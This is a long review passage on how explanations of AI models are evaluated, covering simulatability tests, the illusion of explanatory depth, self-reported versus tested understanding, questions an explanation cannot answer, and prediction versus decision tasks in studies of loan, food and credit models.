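Models used as predictors can also solve the task themselves, as people did with the text reviews. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave predictors a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, but no examples or explanations. The predictors matched the explained model more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets. The researchers had balanced the cases, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would have matched the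 explained model on only half of them. The predictors must therefore have shared many of the model's mistakes. Replacing the answer names with neutral labels created another problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" then just revealed which label stood for which answer.

These predictors do not closely resemble people either. In Hong and Roth's study with volunteers, a language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as the volunteer only about 60 percent of the time. In the wider study, explanations raised the accuracy of two model judges by about .15 and .31 on average, compared with .02 for the volunteers. The comparison is rough because the judges could decline to predict and covered more models and questions, but it gives little reason to treat a model's gain as an estimate of a person's.

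*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check the causes of model behavior that nobody had planted. The researchers look for surprising responses, edit the prompt and measure whether the behavior changes. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30, so the original names had been causing the error.

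Models trained to predict how such edits would change their own responses got better at it, even on kinds of prompts they had not trained on. Training models to explain their behavior in words gave mixed results.

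## How people rate their understanding before and after they are tested

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, many people who predicted the AI's outputs with close to chance accuracy still agreed that they understood how it worked. Psychologists have found that people also overestimate their understanding of everyday objects, and call this the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people lower their estimate of how well they understand a zipper when someone asks them to explain how it works.

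### Zippers, can openers and capital cities

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a can opener. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

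The size of the drop in ratings depended on the kind of knowledge. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report that Rozenblit and Keil found no illusion for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and a much smaller one for facts and stories than for mechanisms. This suggests that the drop was not just an effect of testing making people more modest, because a test on capital cities should then have lowered their ratings just as much.

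Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons for the difference. People who can name the parts of a device often assume they know how the parts work together. People also rarely practice explaining mechanisms and can't easily tell what a complete explanation would contain. A feature attribution could easily encourage the first mistake, because it scores the named inputs without showing how the model combines them.

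### Rating a loan model five times

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure to SHAP feature attributions. Participants played private lenders and saw each borrower's risk of default as estimated by a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests at a time. Red cells marked entries that raised the estimated risk above the average of 32 percent, and blue cells marked entries that lowered it. Pointing at a cell showed the size of the effect; having three or more dependents, for instance, lowered one borrower's estimated risk by seven percentage points.

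Forty people took part in video calls with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. Both groups rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage, but the moderated group skipped the first stage.

| Stage just completed | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Studying predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring predictions with explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Describing in writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
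| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their score and the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the eight questions were forward simulation, in which people chose one of five ranges for a borrower's risk. The other two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Random guessing would give 1.87 correct answers on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both beat guessing by only about one question.

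Between exploring the explanations and seeing their scores, 63 percent of the moderated group and 72 percent of the online group lowered their rating by at least one point. In the moderated group, most of the drop came after the written description, as one would expect from Rozenblit and Keil's work. The online group barely changed its ratings at that stage, then lowered them by a point after seeing the scores. Chromik and colleagues think the online participants put in too little effort to notice the gaps in their knowledge. The online group spent 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 minutes for the moderated group.

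Chromik and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the understanding they gain from these explanations. But the online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, and seeing them raised the rating by only 0.42. Their final rating, given after they had seen both the explanations and the correct answers, was 0.69 below the first. They probably did not know less than at the start, so either the first rating was too high, in which case much of the overestimate did not come from the explanations, or the last one was too low.

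The test scores don't settle this, because the rating scale and the test cover different things. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the inputs, while a 7 meant also understanding how particular input values affect the result and how they interact. Someone who knew that credit history mattered most could reasonably choose a 4 and still be unable to say whether a borrower's risk was 29 or 69 percent.

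### From sixteen loans to a general rule

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they explored the spreadsheet, which gives a more direct view of what they believed. The model used seven entries per borrower, whose values could be combined in 384 ways. One screen showed 16 loans, so it covered at most about 4 percent of the combinations, although participants could load more loans or make up a borrower.

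One participant soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other entries, but after loading several more sets of loans, he found one that contradicted this. Other conclusions, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, were based on a few entries that happened to occur together and didn't account for the effect of another entry, such as gender. Some participants assumed that each additional dependent would change the risk in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when that didn't happen.

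All six participants noticed that the entries interacted, but they often misjudged how much the interactions mattered. Some said they found it hard to tell when an unusual case should change their idea of the whole model. The attributions helped little with this, because each one describes the contributions to a single prediction, and the same entry can have a different effect for another borrower. Six people are too few to show how common these mistakes are.

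### A corrected illusion or a loss of confidence

The drop in ratings might mean that people discovered what they didn't know about the model, or that a difficult test made them less confident in general. Ratings stayed level or rose slightly after the eight prediction questions, then fell when people saw how many they had answered correctly, so the difficult questions alone did not cause the drop.

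A disappointing score can lower confidence without correcting a mistake. Online participants tended to lower their ratings even when they got five of eight answers right, nearly twice their group's average and far above the two or so expected from guessing. The feedback showed their answers beside the AI's predictions, along with the attributions for each loan and their total score. Some of these people may have found real gaps in their knowledge by studying the loans they got wrong. But someone who didn't know how low a guessing score would be could regard five as a poor result.

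Chromik and colleagues had no control group. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) shows why one is needed. In one experiment, 156 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them and then rated all six again. Another 172 people copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device. A further experiment replaced four of the devices with natural phenomena and economic questions. The table shows how far the ratings fell on a seven-point scale.

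| | Six devices | Mixed topics |
|---|---|---|
| The item people explained | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| The items they did not explain | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All items, after copying text | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Trying to explain a zipper made people rate their understanding of snow lower. Even copying text lowered ratings half as much as explaining a device did. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people may take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high, or may start to interpret "understanding" more strictly. They also note that the uneven group sizes could mean that more people dropped out when they had to explain something, which would make the groups less comparable.

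The online group's drop of 0.14 after describing the loan model is about the same as the drop after copying text. The moderated group's drop of 0.65 at that stage and the online group's drop of 0.99 after the scores are much larger, so repeated rating probably doesn't explain them, though a general loss of confidence still could.

To find out why ratings fall after a test, researchers could add a group that explores the loan model, rates its understanding of it, and then takes an equally difficult test on an unrelated subject. If this group scored similarly low and then lowered its ratings of the loan model just as far, the drop would have little to do with gaps in people's knowledge of the model. Another group could copy text between the two ratings, to measure the effect of being asked twice.

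Researchers could also usefully compare people randomly assigned to take either an easy or a difficult test on the loan model. Both groups would know about the same amount beforehand, so if they saw their scores but not the correct answers, any difference in their later ratings would come from the difficulty of the questions.

If feedback corrects the illusion of understanding, ratings should also become more accurate, so that the people who rate themselves highest are the ones who know most. Researchers would need a new test to check this, because people who have just seen their score on the old test can base their rating on it.

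### Explanations without information

Researchers can also test self-reports by giving some people empty explanations and checking whether their ratings are lower. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared placebic explanations, which sound like reasons but carry no usable information, with actionable ones that people could apply to new cases. The idea of placebic information comes from a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, in which people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences.

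Participants chose the age at which someone should start claiming US Social Security benefits. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments, but for fewer years. Participants saw each person's age, lifespan, marital status and basic benefit amount. An online calculator supplied the best answer, so the system's output was correct by definition, as in the alien game.

Shymanski and colleagues divided 189 people into three groups of 63. Everyone practiced on ten scenarios and saw the best filing ages after each one. One group received no explanations, one received placebic explanations, and one received actionable explanations. For a single person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The actionable explanation was that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly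 payments. Participants then completed ten test scenarios without explanations, with a bonus for accurate answers.

| Average error, in years | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

On the test, the actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). Its advantage over the group without explanations was not quite significant (p = 0.073), although the actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses. Nobody became very good at the task. Someone guessing a random age from 62 to 70 would be off by 2.2 to 4 years on average, depending on the correct age.

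After the test, participants rated their agreement with statements about the practice section, the AI agent and the agent's explanations. The paper reports that people found placebic and actionable explanations equally satisfying, but this is clear only for satisfaction with the agent, where the average ratings were almost identical. Two of the three statements in that rating were about enjoyment, so unsurprisingly it did not reflect learning.

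Participants also rated three statements about whether the explanations had helped, for example by giving useful insight for later scenarios. The actionable group rated its explanations about 0.3 standard deviations higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). In an experiment of this size, a true difference that small would reach significance less than half the time, so people may have noticed to some extent that the placebic explanations were less useful.

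Satisfaction was only weakly related to performance. People who made larger errors on the test tended to be less satisfied with the practice section (a correlation of −0.39) and to find the explanations less helpful (−0.32), but they were about as satisfied with the agent as people who made smaller errors (−0.07). The strongest of these correlations accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in errors.

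The survey's timing probably made the relationship between ratings and performance look stronger than it was. Participants saw their error and bonus after every test scenario, and one of the statements they rated later was "The practice section prepared me well for the test section," which they could judge from their results. Participants in Chromik and colleagues' study also revised their ratings after seeing their scores, so ratings collected before the test would probably predict performance less well.

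### The case for asking people anyway

Self-reports take much less work than tests. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) used 12 questions to measure what people knew about an AI system, and a researcher had to mark the three open-ended ones. They measured perceived understanding with a single rating. A rating also needs no ground truth, so researchers can use it with systems whose real rule is too complicated to state.

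A rating can also capture confidence, which a knowledge test usually doesn't. A loan officer who understands a model but doubts her understanding may hesitate to challenge a bad decision, while one who is wrongly confident may see no need to check it. Researchers need both a rating and a test to tell these two officers apart.

Self-reports might also predict whether people will use a system, since people normally decide this without taking a test. Nimmo and colleagues' results offer only limited support. Their 149 participants spent up to 20 minutes checking comments that an AI had labeled toxic or non-toxic, with LIME explanations showing which words had influenced each label. Participants who thought they understood the system better trusted it slightly more (a correlation of 0.20), but they were not more engaged in finding its mistakes (−0.10). Those with higher knowledge scores were more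 engaged in finding mistakes (0.19). This is a weak test because the participants had accepted a paid task and were not choosing whether to adopt the system.

Perceived understanding was almost uncorrelated with the knowledge score (0.014). With 149 people, the true correlation is unlikely to be above about 0.17. Baer and colleagues found stronger correlations when the heatmaps were fully correct, so ratings may be more informative in some settings than in others.

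The wording of the rating question may be part of the problem. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Mara's 6 out of 7 would be a fair answer if she took "I understand how the model decides" to mean she knew how to get a loan. Chromik and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by explaining what levels 1, 4 and 7 of their scale meant.

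### Adding text to a chart

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) shows how much a researcher can learn from ratings alone. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote explanations of seven charts of the kind that XAI methods produce, including SHAP and LIME plots. The 128 participants saw every chart with the text in one half of the experiment and without it in the other, and the order of the halves was random. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 whether they understood how the model being explained works and whether they trusted its prediction.

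With the text, the average rating of understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding ratings rose for all seven charts, and there was a similar increase in an earlier experiment with 63 people, which used text from an older model. Because the same people rated the same charts with and without the text, this is good evidence that the text made people feel they understood more.

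Participants in the study by Truss and colleagues rated their own understanding, but they did not have to answer questions about the charts or predict what a model would do. Their ratings are therefore not evidence that they understood more. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have improved people's understanding or only created an illusion of it, and they recommend that future studies add objective tests of comprehension.

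The researchers also found that trust rose mainly among people whose ratings of understanding rose, which fits the idea that understanding the model leads people to trust it. But people might have given higher ratings on both questions just because they liked the text. The text also gave reasons for trust unrelated to how the model works. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention relevant improvements in accuracy, and its text about a circuit-board inspection system reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. Perceived understanding rose most for this system's chart, by 0.53 points.

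It is also unclear how carefully people read the text. The circuit-board explanation is about 200 words long and would take most people close to a minute to read. But across the seven charts, people spent only about 5 percent longer on pages with text, a difference that was not statistically significant. They may have skimmed the text, or read it instead of studying the chart.

It would help to add a third condition with placebic text of the same length, which could describe the chart in general terms without explaining how to read it or what it showed about the model. If ratings rose by 0.35 points with that text too, the increase would not depend on the information in the explanations. If ratings rose less, people would be responding to the content, but the researchers would still need scored questions to find out whether people had understood it.

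## Testing whether people know what an explanation does not say

A person can correctly answer every question about the content of an explanation and still believe things about the model that the explanation doesn't support. Mara learned from her counterfactual only that the model would have approved $9,000 for her, but she took this as a limit for everyone and wrongly predicted that the model would refuse her neighbor. If the model had refused the neighbor, her prediction would have counted as correct on the forward simulation test, even though her reasoning was just as unsupported.

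### One question with an answer and one without

A knowledge test can catch this mistake if some of its questions have no answer in the explanation. Suppose Mara gets these two questions, each with the options "yes", "no" and "cannot tell from this explanation":

- Would the model have approved Mara's application if she had asked for $9,000 and changed nothing else?
- Would the model approve $20,000 for her neighbor, who has an income of $5,000 and no debt?

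The counterfactual specifies the answer to the question about Mara, which is "yes". It leaves the answer about her neighbor unspecified, so the correct response to that question is "cannot tell". A researcher can check this by looking for two rules that fit the explanation but give different results for the neighbor. Under its real rule, the bank refuses Mara's request for $11,000, would accept one for $9,000, and approves the neighbor. If the bank instead refused every request above $9,000, Mara's results would be the same but the neighbor would be turned down.

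The question must be about what the explanation establishes, because the model does produce a definite output for the neighbor. "Cannot tell" also differs from "I do not know", which describes the person rather than the explanation. Kuhl and colleagues removed "I do not know" answers before scoring one of their alien-feeding experiments, but removing "cannot tell" answers here would discard correct ones.

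Suppose a test has four questions about specified information and six about unspecified information. The table shows how three kinds of reader would score.

| | Specified (4) | Unspecified (6) | Total (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what the explanation covers | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Finds an answer to everything | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Always ticks "cannot tell" | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If the test had only the four specified questions, a reader who thinks the explanation answers everything would get full marks and look as well informed as one who knows its limits. The total score is not much better, because someone who understood nothing scores higher than someone who at least read the explanation correctly. Researchers therefore need to report the two scores separately.

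### Easy explanations and overconfident readers

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports an online study that tested 200 people on both kinds of information. The study compared four types of explanation: a description of the model's architecture, a plot of its decision surface (the output for each combination of inputs), counterfactuals, and feature importance (also called feature attribution).

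Feature importance and decision surfaces were easy to understand, but people who saw them were especially likely to infer things the explanations did not convey. People's confidence was in line with their accuracy on information the explanation specified, but those who misinterpreted an explanation tended to be overconfident. Asking people how sure they are would not reliably expose these mistakes.

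The result could reflect confusion rather than extra care prompted by harder explanations. Someone who doesn't understand a description of a model's architecture might tick "cannot tell" and be marked correct. A high score on unspecified information is good evidence of understanding only if the same people also do well on specified information.

### How nine people went beyond the charts

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) looked more closely at how people reach these conclusions. They trained a neural network on credit data to score applicants from 0 to 100, with 50 needed for a higher credit limit. They then interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an applicant called Alex, who had scored 31.

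Each person saw three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time: a SHAP feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. The researchers asked four questions about each explanation and had people describe how they reached their answers. The table shows how many of the nine people drew a conclusion that the explanation could not support.

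| Question about Alex | Attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features mattered most? | answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did the current value of a feature help or hurt? | answerable | 4 | 6 |
| Would increasing a feature raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | answerable |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | answerable | answerable |

All nine participants took a steep or oddly shaped curve to mean that the feature had mattered a lot to Alex's score. They also assumed that his curves would apply to other applicants, much as people in Chromik and colleagues' study generalized from a few loans to the whole model.

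The attribution mistake is harder to see. One participant reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be too low and Alex should increase them. Suppose a model adds up points for each feature, and gives 4 points for no past loans, 16 for three, 4 for six and 0 for nine. For this model, SHAP shows an applicant's points for the feature minus the average. If the average is 10, applicants with no loans and with six loans will both see a bar of −6. Three more loans would help the applicant with none but hurt the one with six.

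The researchers may have been too generous in counting the question of how Alex could reach 50 as answerable from the ICE curves. They report that all nine people answered it by adding up the effects of several changes. But each curve holds the other features fixed, so adding the effects works only if the features do not interact. The later online study avoided the problem by asking for a change to a single feature.

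### More explanations on the screen

People may draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support simply because it lacks the information they want. If so, showing them more explanations should help. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) proposed pairing explanations so that each makes up for what the other leaves out.

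The researchers next showed interview participants all three explanations on one dashboard. Together, the explanations contained the answers to all four questions, but participants still did not reliably correct themselves. They tended to choose a favorite explanation and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One participant had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the attribution roughly agreed, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another found the attribution confusing and ignored it.

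A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. It never told people why the first explanation could not answer their question. After reading about feature attributions, one person still wanted to rank features by the ICE curves because they also showed the effects of changes. The study observed nine people and did not count how many changed their minds, so it shows that people can keep making this mistake after getting better information, but not how often they do.

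The researchers then built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot based on the language model GPT-5.1. It works out what the user wants to know and checks this against a prepared description of what the current explanation covers. If the explanation doesn't contain the answer, the chatbot says why and then shows one that does. For example, if a user looking at an ICE curve asked which feature matters most, the chatbot would explain that the curve can't rank features because it varies one at a time, and would then show an attribution.

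### Testing the Explanation Navigator

In the online experiment, 316 people each saw either attributions or ICE curves. About a third had only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. Another third used a limited chatbot that explained why a question was unanswerable but did not show another explanation. The rest used the full Navigator. After practicing on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. As in the example above, four questions were answerable, and "cannot tell from this explanation" was the correct answer to the other six.

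| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limited chatbot | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attributions, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

All differences between the groups on the unanswerable questions were statistically significant. People with the full Navigator also scored 13.4 percentage points higher than people with the explanation alone on the answerable questions about ICE curves.

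Scores without a chatbot were low. Most of the unanswerable questions had three or four options, so random guessing would get about 28 percent right with attributions and between 21 and 24 percent with ICE curves. People who had only the attributions did no better than chance, and those who had only the ICE curves did worse. They answered most of the questions about specified information correctly, so they were not guessing, but they usually chose a definite answer to the questions that had none.

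Ticking "cannot tell" more often could have raised people's overall scores. Someone who ticked it ten times would have scored 60 percent, while the group with attributions alone scored about 44 percent, calculated from its two separate scores (the paper gives 49.3 percent, which doesn't match them). But people with the full Navigator must have become better at telling the two kinds of question apart, because their scores on the answerable questions rose for both types of explanation. If the chatbots had only taught them to tick "cannot tell" more often, those scores would have fallen.

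It is less clear how far this skill extends. The researchers told chatbot users to find out what the explanation could and could not provide, and suggested questions much like those on the test, such as whether a better on-time payment rate would raise the applicant's score. They also drew on mistakes from the interviews when they wrote the chatbot's descriptions of each explanation. Chatbot users therefore practiced the kinds of questions they would face on the test. The group without a chatbot did not get this practice and finished about six minutes sooner.

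The two chatbot groups are a fairer comparison, because they had the same instructions and spent about the same time on the study. The group using the full Navigator scored 16 points higher than the limited chatbot group on unanswerable questions about attributions and 26 points higher on those about ICE curves, so seeing a second explanation did help. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people notice what the first explanation lacks when they contrast it with the second. They did not test a chatbot that showed the second explanation without discussing the limits of the first, so the evidence that people need both comes from the interviews.

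The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they rated the explanations to understand, although the share of unanswerable questions that people recognized more than doubled. For attributions, people who used the limited chatbot rated the explanation as less detailed than the other two groups did. They had probably noticed what was missing, but a researcher who relied on that rating might conclude that the chatbot had made the explanation worse.

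### When it is reasonable to go further

Marking someone wrong for an inference that is sensible and often correct may seem unfair. People routinely learn more from explanations than the words state. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, give the example of Suzy, who had to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school and was good at only one of them. When she says she got in because she passed anatomy, listeners infer that anatomy was her weak subject. People tend to mention the unexpected cause when an outcome required two causes, so the one she names is informative. In two experiments, people systematically drew inferences of this kind.

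*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by whether it changes listeners' beliefs in ways that help them reach their goals. By that standard, a good explanation could work largely through what listeners infer beyond what it states.

This reasoning depends on how the speaker chooses what to mention. A loan officer who told Mara to ask for less might have picked the requested amount because it mattered most, but the algorithm that computed her counterfactual may have searched only for a small change that would flip the decision. Under the bank's rule, $2,000 less debt would have worked just as well. The seven people who thought the features in Alex's counterfactual were the most important were treating an algorithm's output like advice from a person.

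*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines the inference from a negative bar to "increase this feature". In one very simple family of models, the sign of a SHAP attribution points in the wrong direction between 25 and 50 percent of the time, so a reader who trusts it is still right at least half the time. For more flexible models, the paper proves there is no such guarantee. SHAP compares an applicant with a set of other cases, some of them very different. Changing how the model treats those distant cases can therefore give the applicant's bar any value, without changing what the model does near the applicant. In experiments with neural networks trained on real data, SHAP was close to random guessing at showing which way to change a feature.

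From what they already know about lending, people would also expect a better payment record to raise a credit score, and they would probably be right. But that knowledge doesn't come from the chart, so "cannot tell from this explanation" is still the correct answer to the question as worded.

A fairer test would ask separately how likely the score is to rise and whether the explanation is enough to determine whether it will. The researcher can find out whether the score rises by running the model on the changed application, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for questions of this kind. She can then grade the stated probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 if the score rises, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower Brier score is better.

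Suppose an inference is right 70 percent of the time. Someone who always gives it a probability of 70 percent will have an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who declines to guess and always says 50 percent will average 0.25, and someone who is always certain the inference is right will average 0.30. A reasonable guess therefore scores better than declining to guess, but certainty scores worse. If the inference were right 90 percent of the time, certainty would average 0.10, much better than declining to guess. The researcher would still need the second question to find out whether the reader knew that the explanation had not settled the matter.

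## Predicting the AI versus making a good decision with it

Knowing the limits of an explanation matters most when someone has to act on the AI's advice. Many studies instead ask people to predict what the AI will do, because predictions are easy to score and realistic decisions are hard to stage. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether findings from prediction tasks hold when people make decisions. They used the same pictures and nearly the same explanations in both kinds of task. People preferred one style of explanation when they predicted the AI and the other when they made the decision themselves.

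### Two ways to explain the fat on a plate

Participants saw 24 photographs of food and a question about each, such as whether fat made up at least 30 percent of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered 18 of the questions correctly. The researchers fixed the positions of its six errors, with three in each half of the session.

One style of explanation showed four other plates with known fat content that the AI had rated as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized. Buçinca and colleagues call the examples inductive, because people have to generalize from cases, and the lists deductive, because people start from general rules. The lists leave part of the rule unstated, though, because someone who reads that the AI recognized nuts, cream cheese and cake still has to know which of these are fatty.

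In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw an explanation and the plate's true fat content, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the plates themselves without knowing the fat content. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its answers, and 65 saw its answers with explanations. Everyone who received explanations saw examples for half the plates and ingredient lists for the other half.

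| | Predicting, examples | Predicting, ingredients | Deciding, examples | Deciding, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 72% | 72% | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this style more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this style | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

In the prediction columns, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the AI's answer, even when the AI was wrong. Both 72 percent figures follow from the published overall accuracy, which was 64 percent for both styles.

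Trust and preference favored the examples in the prediction task and the ingredient lists in the decision task. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers found the same main results when they repeated both experiments. The two styles tied on accuracy in the prediction task, and in the decision task their accuracy differed significantly only when the AI was wrong (p = 0.01). A researcher who ran only the prediction task would have chosen the examples because people liked them, without evidence that they also helped people catch errors. One who ran the decision task but recorded only trust and preference would have chosen the ingredient lists, with which people caught fewer errors.

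Explanations improved decisions overall. People were right 46 percent of the time without the AI, 68 percent with its answers alone and 74 percent with both answers and explanations. But anyone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75 percent.

### Paying attention to the explanation

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People cannot predict the AI's answer without studying its explanation, so they prefer the style that is easier to work with. In the prediction task, 61 percent said the ingredient lists required more thinking. In the decision task, the AI's answer is already on the screen, and people can accept it without reading further. The researchers suspect that people accepted the answer this way more often with the lists, and that a demanding explanation may also have made the AI seem more competent.

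The scores fit this account. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who gets a question wrong after wrong advice has followed that advice. People therefore agreed with the AI about 74 percent of the time with ingredient lists and 68 percent with examples. But the experiment did not measure how closely people read the explanations, and the tasks differed in other ways. Participants saw the true fat content only in the prediction task, and the explanations were worded to support a visible answer only in the decision task.

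The photographs may also have exposed some errors at a glance. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A user can easily see that four pictures of fries don't match a picture of churros, but has to read the words "sweet potato" to get any help from them.

The researchers then watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. These opinions resemble those from the online prediction task, even though these participants were making decisions. Buçinca and colleagues think talking about the explanations made people pay attention to them. The group was small, and its members may have differed from online workers in other ways. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Baer and colleagues'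 proposal to have people think aloud while predicting an AI, because doing so might change how they use the explanation.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides stronger evidence that predicting a model well and using its advice well don't always go together, because it tested both in the same people. In the experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, and about 1,000 of these people had help from a model. Those who had help guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Some saw the model's formula, with either two or eight inputs, and others saw a black box. The model's predictions were the same in every version.

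People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's prices. They did not follow the model more closely than other participants on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. On two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the model's price was much too high, and people who could see a formula corrected it less than people who saw a black box. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments essentially eliminated this disadvantage.

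This complicates the account based on effort. Everyone with a model had just tried to predict its output, so they had a reason to study the formula. Some still missed the odd apartment, perhaps because the formula distracted them. Getting people to study an explanation will not necessarily make them better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

### Predicting every answer and gaining nothing

Even a careful reader may gain nothing from understanding the AI. Suppose Omar, a loan officer at Mara's bank, reviews 20 applications. The model is right about who will repay in 16 cases and wrong in four. Omar has learned the bank's six-times-income rule and correctly predicts all 20 of the model's answers. His colleague Lena doesn't know the rule and sees only the model's answers.

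If both follow the model every time, both make 16 good decisions. Omar gets a perfect score on a forward simulation test, but at work he can already see the model's answer on the screen. To do better than Lena, he has to find the model's four errors, and he can't identify them from the rule. If he overrules five answers at random, he can expect to turn four good decisions into bad ones and correct one bad one, leaving him with 13 good decisions.

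Now suppose Omar knows that two rejected applicants are ski instructors who applied in summer, when they earn little, and that they can easily afford their loans. He also knows that the rule uses current monthly income, so he can see why the model underestimated them. He overrules it in both cases and makes 18 good decisions. Lena might know the same two people, but she can't tell whether the model already accounts for seasonal work.

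Omar's knowledge of the rule became useful only when he combined it with the kind of intuition that Chen and colleagues describe. But participants in their experiments agreed with the model more often when its explanation matched what they already believed, so an officer whose intuition about ski instructors is wrong might become more confident in a bad recommendation.

### Accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong

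Decision accuracy has a problem of its own as a measure of learning, because it combines two ways of responding to advice. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a person answers correctly in a share *c* of those cases and a share *w* of the others, her overall accuracy is

*ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*

For the food experiment, this gives 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63, or about 74 percent, with examples, and about 73 percent with ingredient lists. The researchers chose *a*, the share of the time the AI was right. If it had been right 95 percent of the time and people had responded to its advice in the same way, the lists would have led by 79 to 77 percent. If it had been right 60 percent of the time, the examples would have led by 72 to 68 percent. The lists overtake the examples when the AI's accuracy reaches about 83 percent.

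These figures are only illustrative. People would probably respond differently to a better or worse AI, and the small advantage of the lists when the AI was right was not statistically significant. But the figures show that an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people more willing to agree with an AI that is usually right, and that the same explanation could lower accuracy if the AI were less reliable.

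In the loan study from *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, participants read that the AI was 83 percent accurate, but it was wrong about three of the eight loans in the main session. The researchers included extra errors to study overreliance. A participant who reasonably trusted the stated figure and followed every recommendation would have scored 62.5 percent.

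### In defense of prediction tests

The main argument for keeping prediction tests is that task performance depends on both what people know about the AI and how much they rely on it. Baer and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with deliberately wrong explanations measured how well people and the AI performed together. In one, people identified birds less accurately when the explanations were wrong. They might have misunderstood the AI, or stopped trusting it and ignored good advice. Baer and colleagues' own task avoids this ambiguity because people had no advice to accept or reject, and prior skill could not help them.

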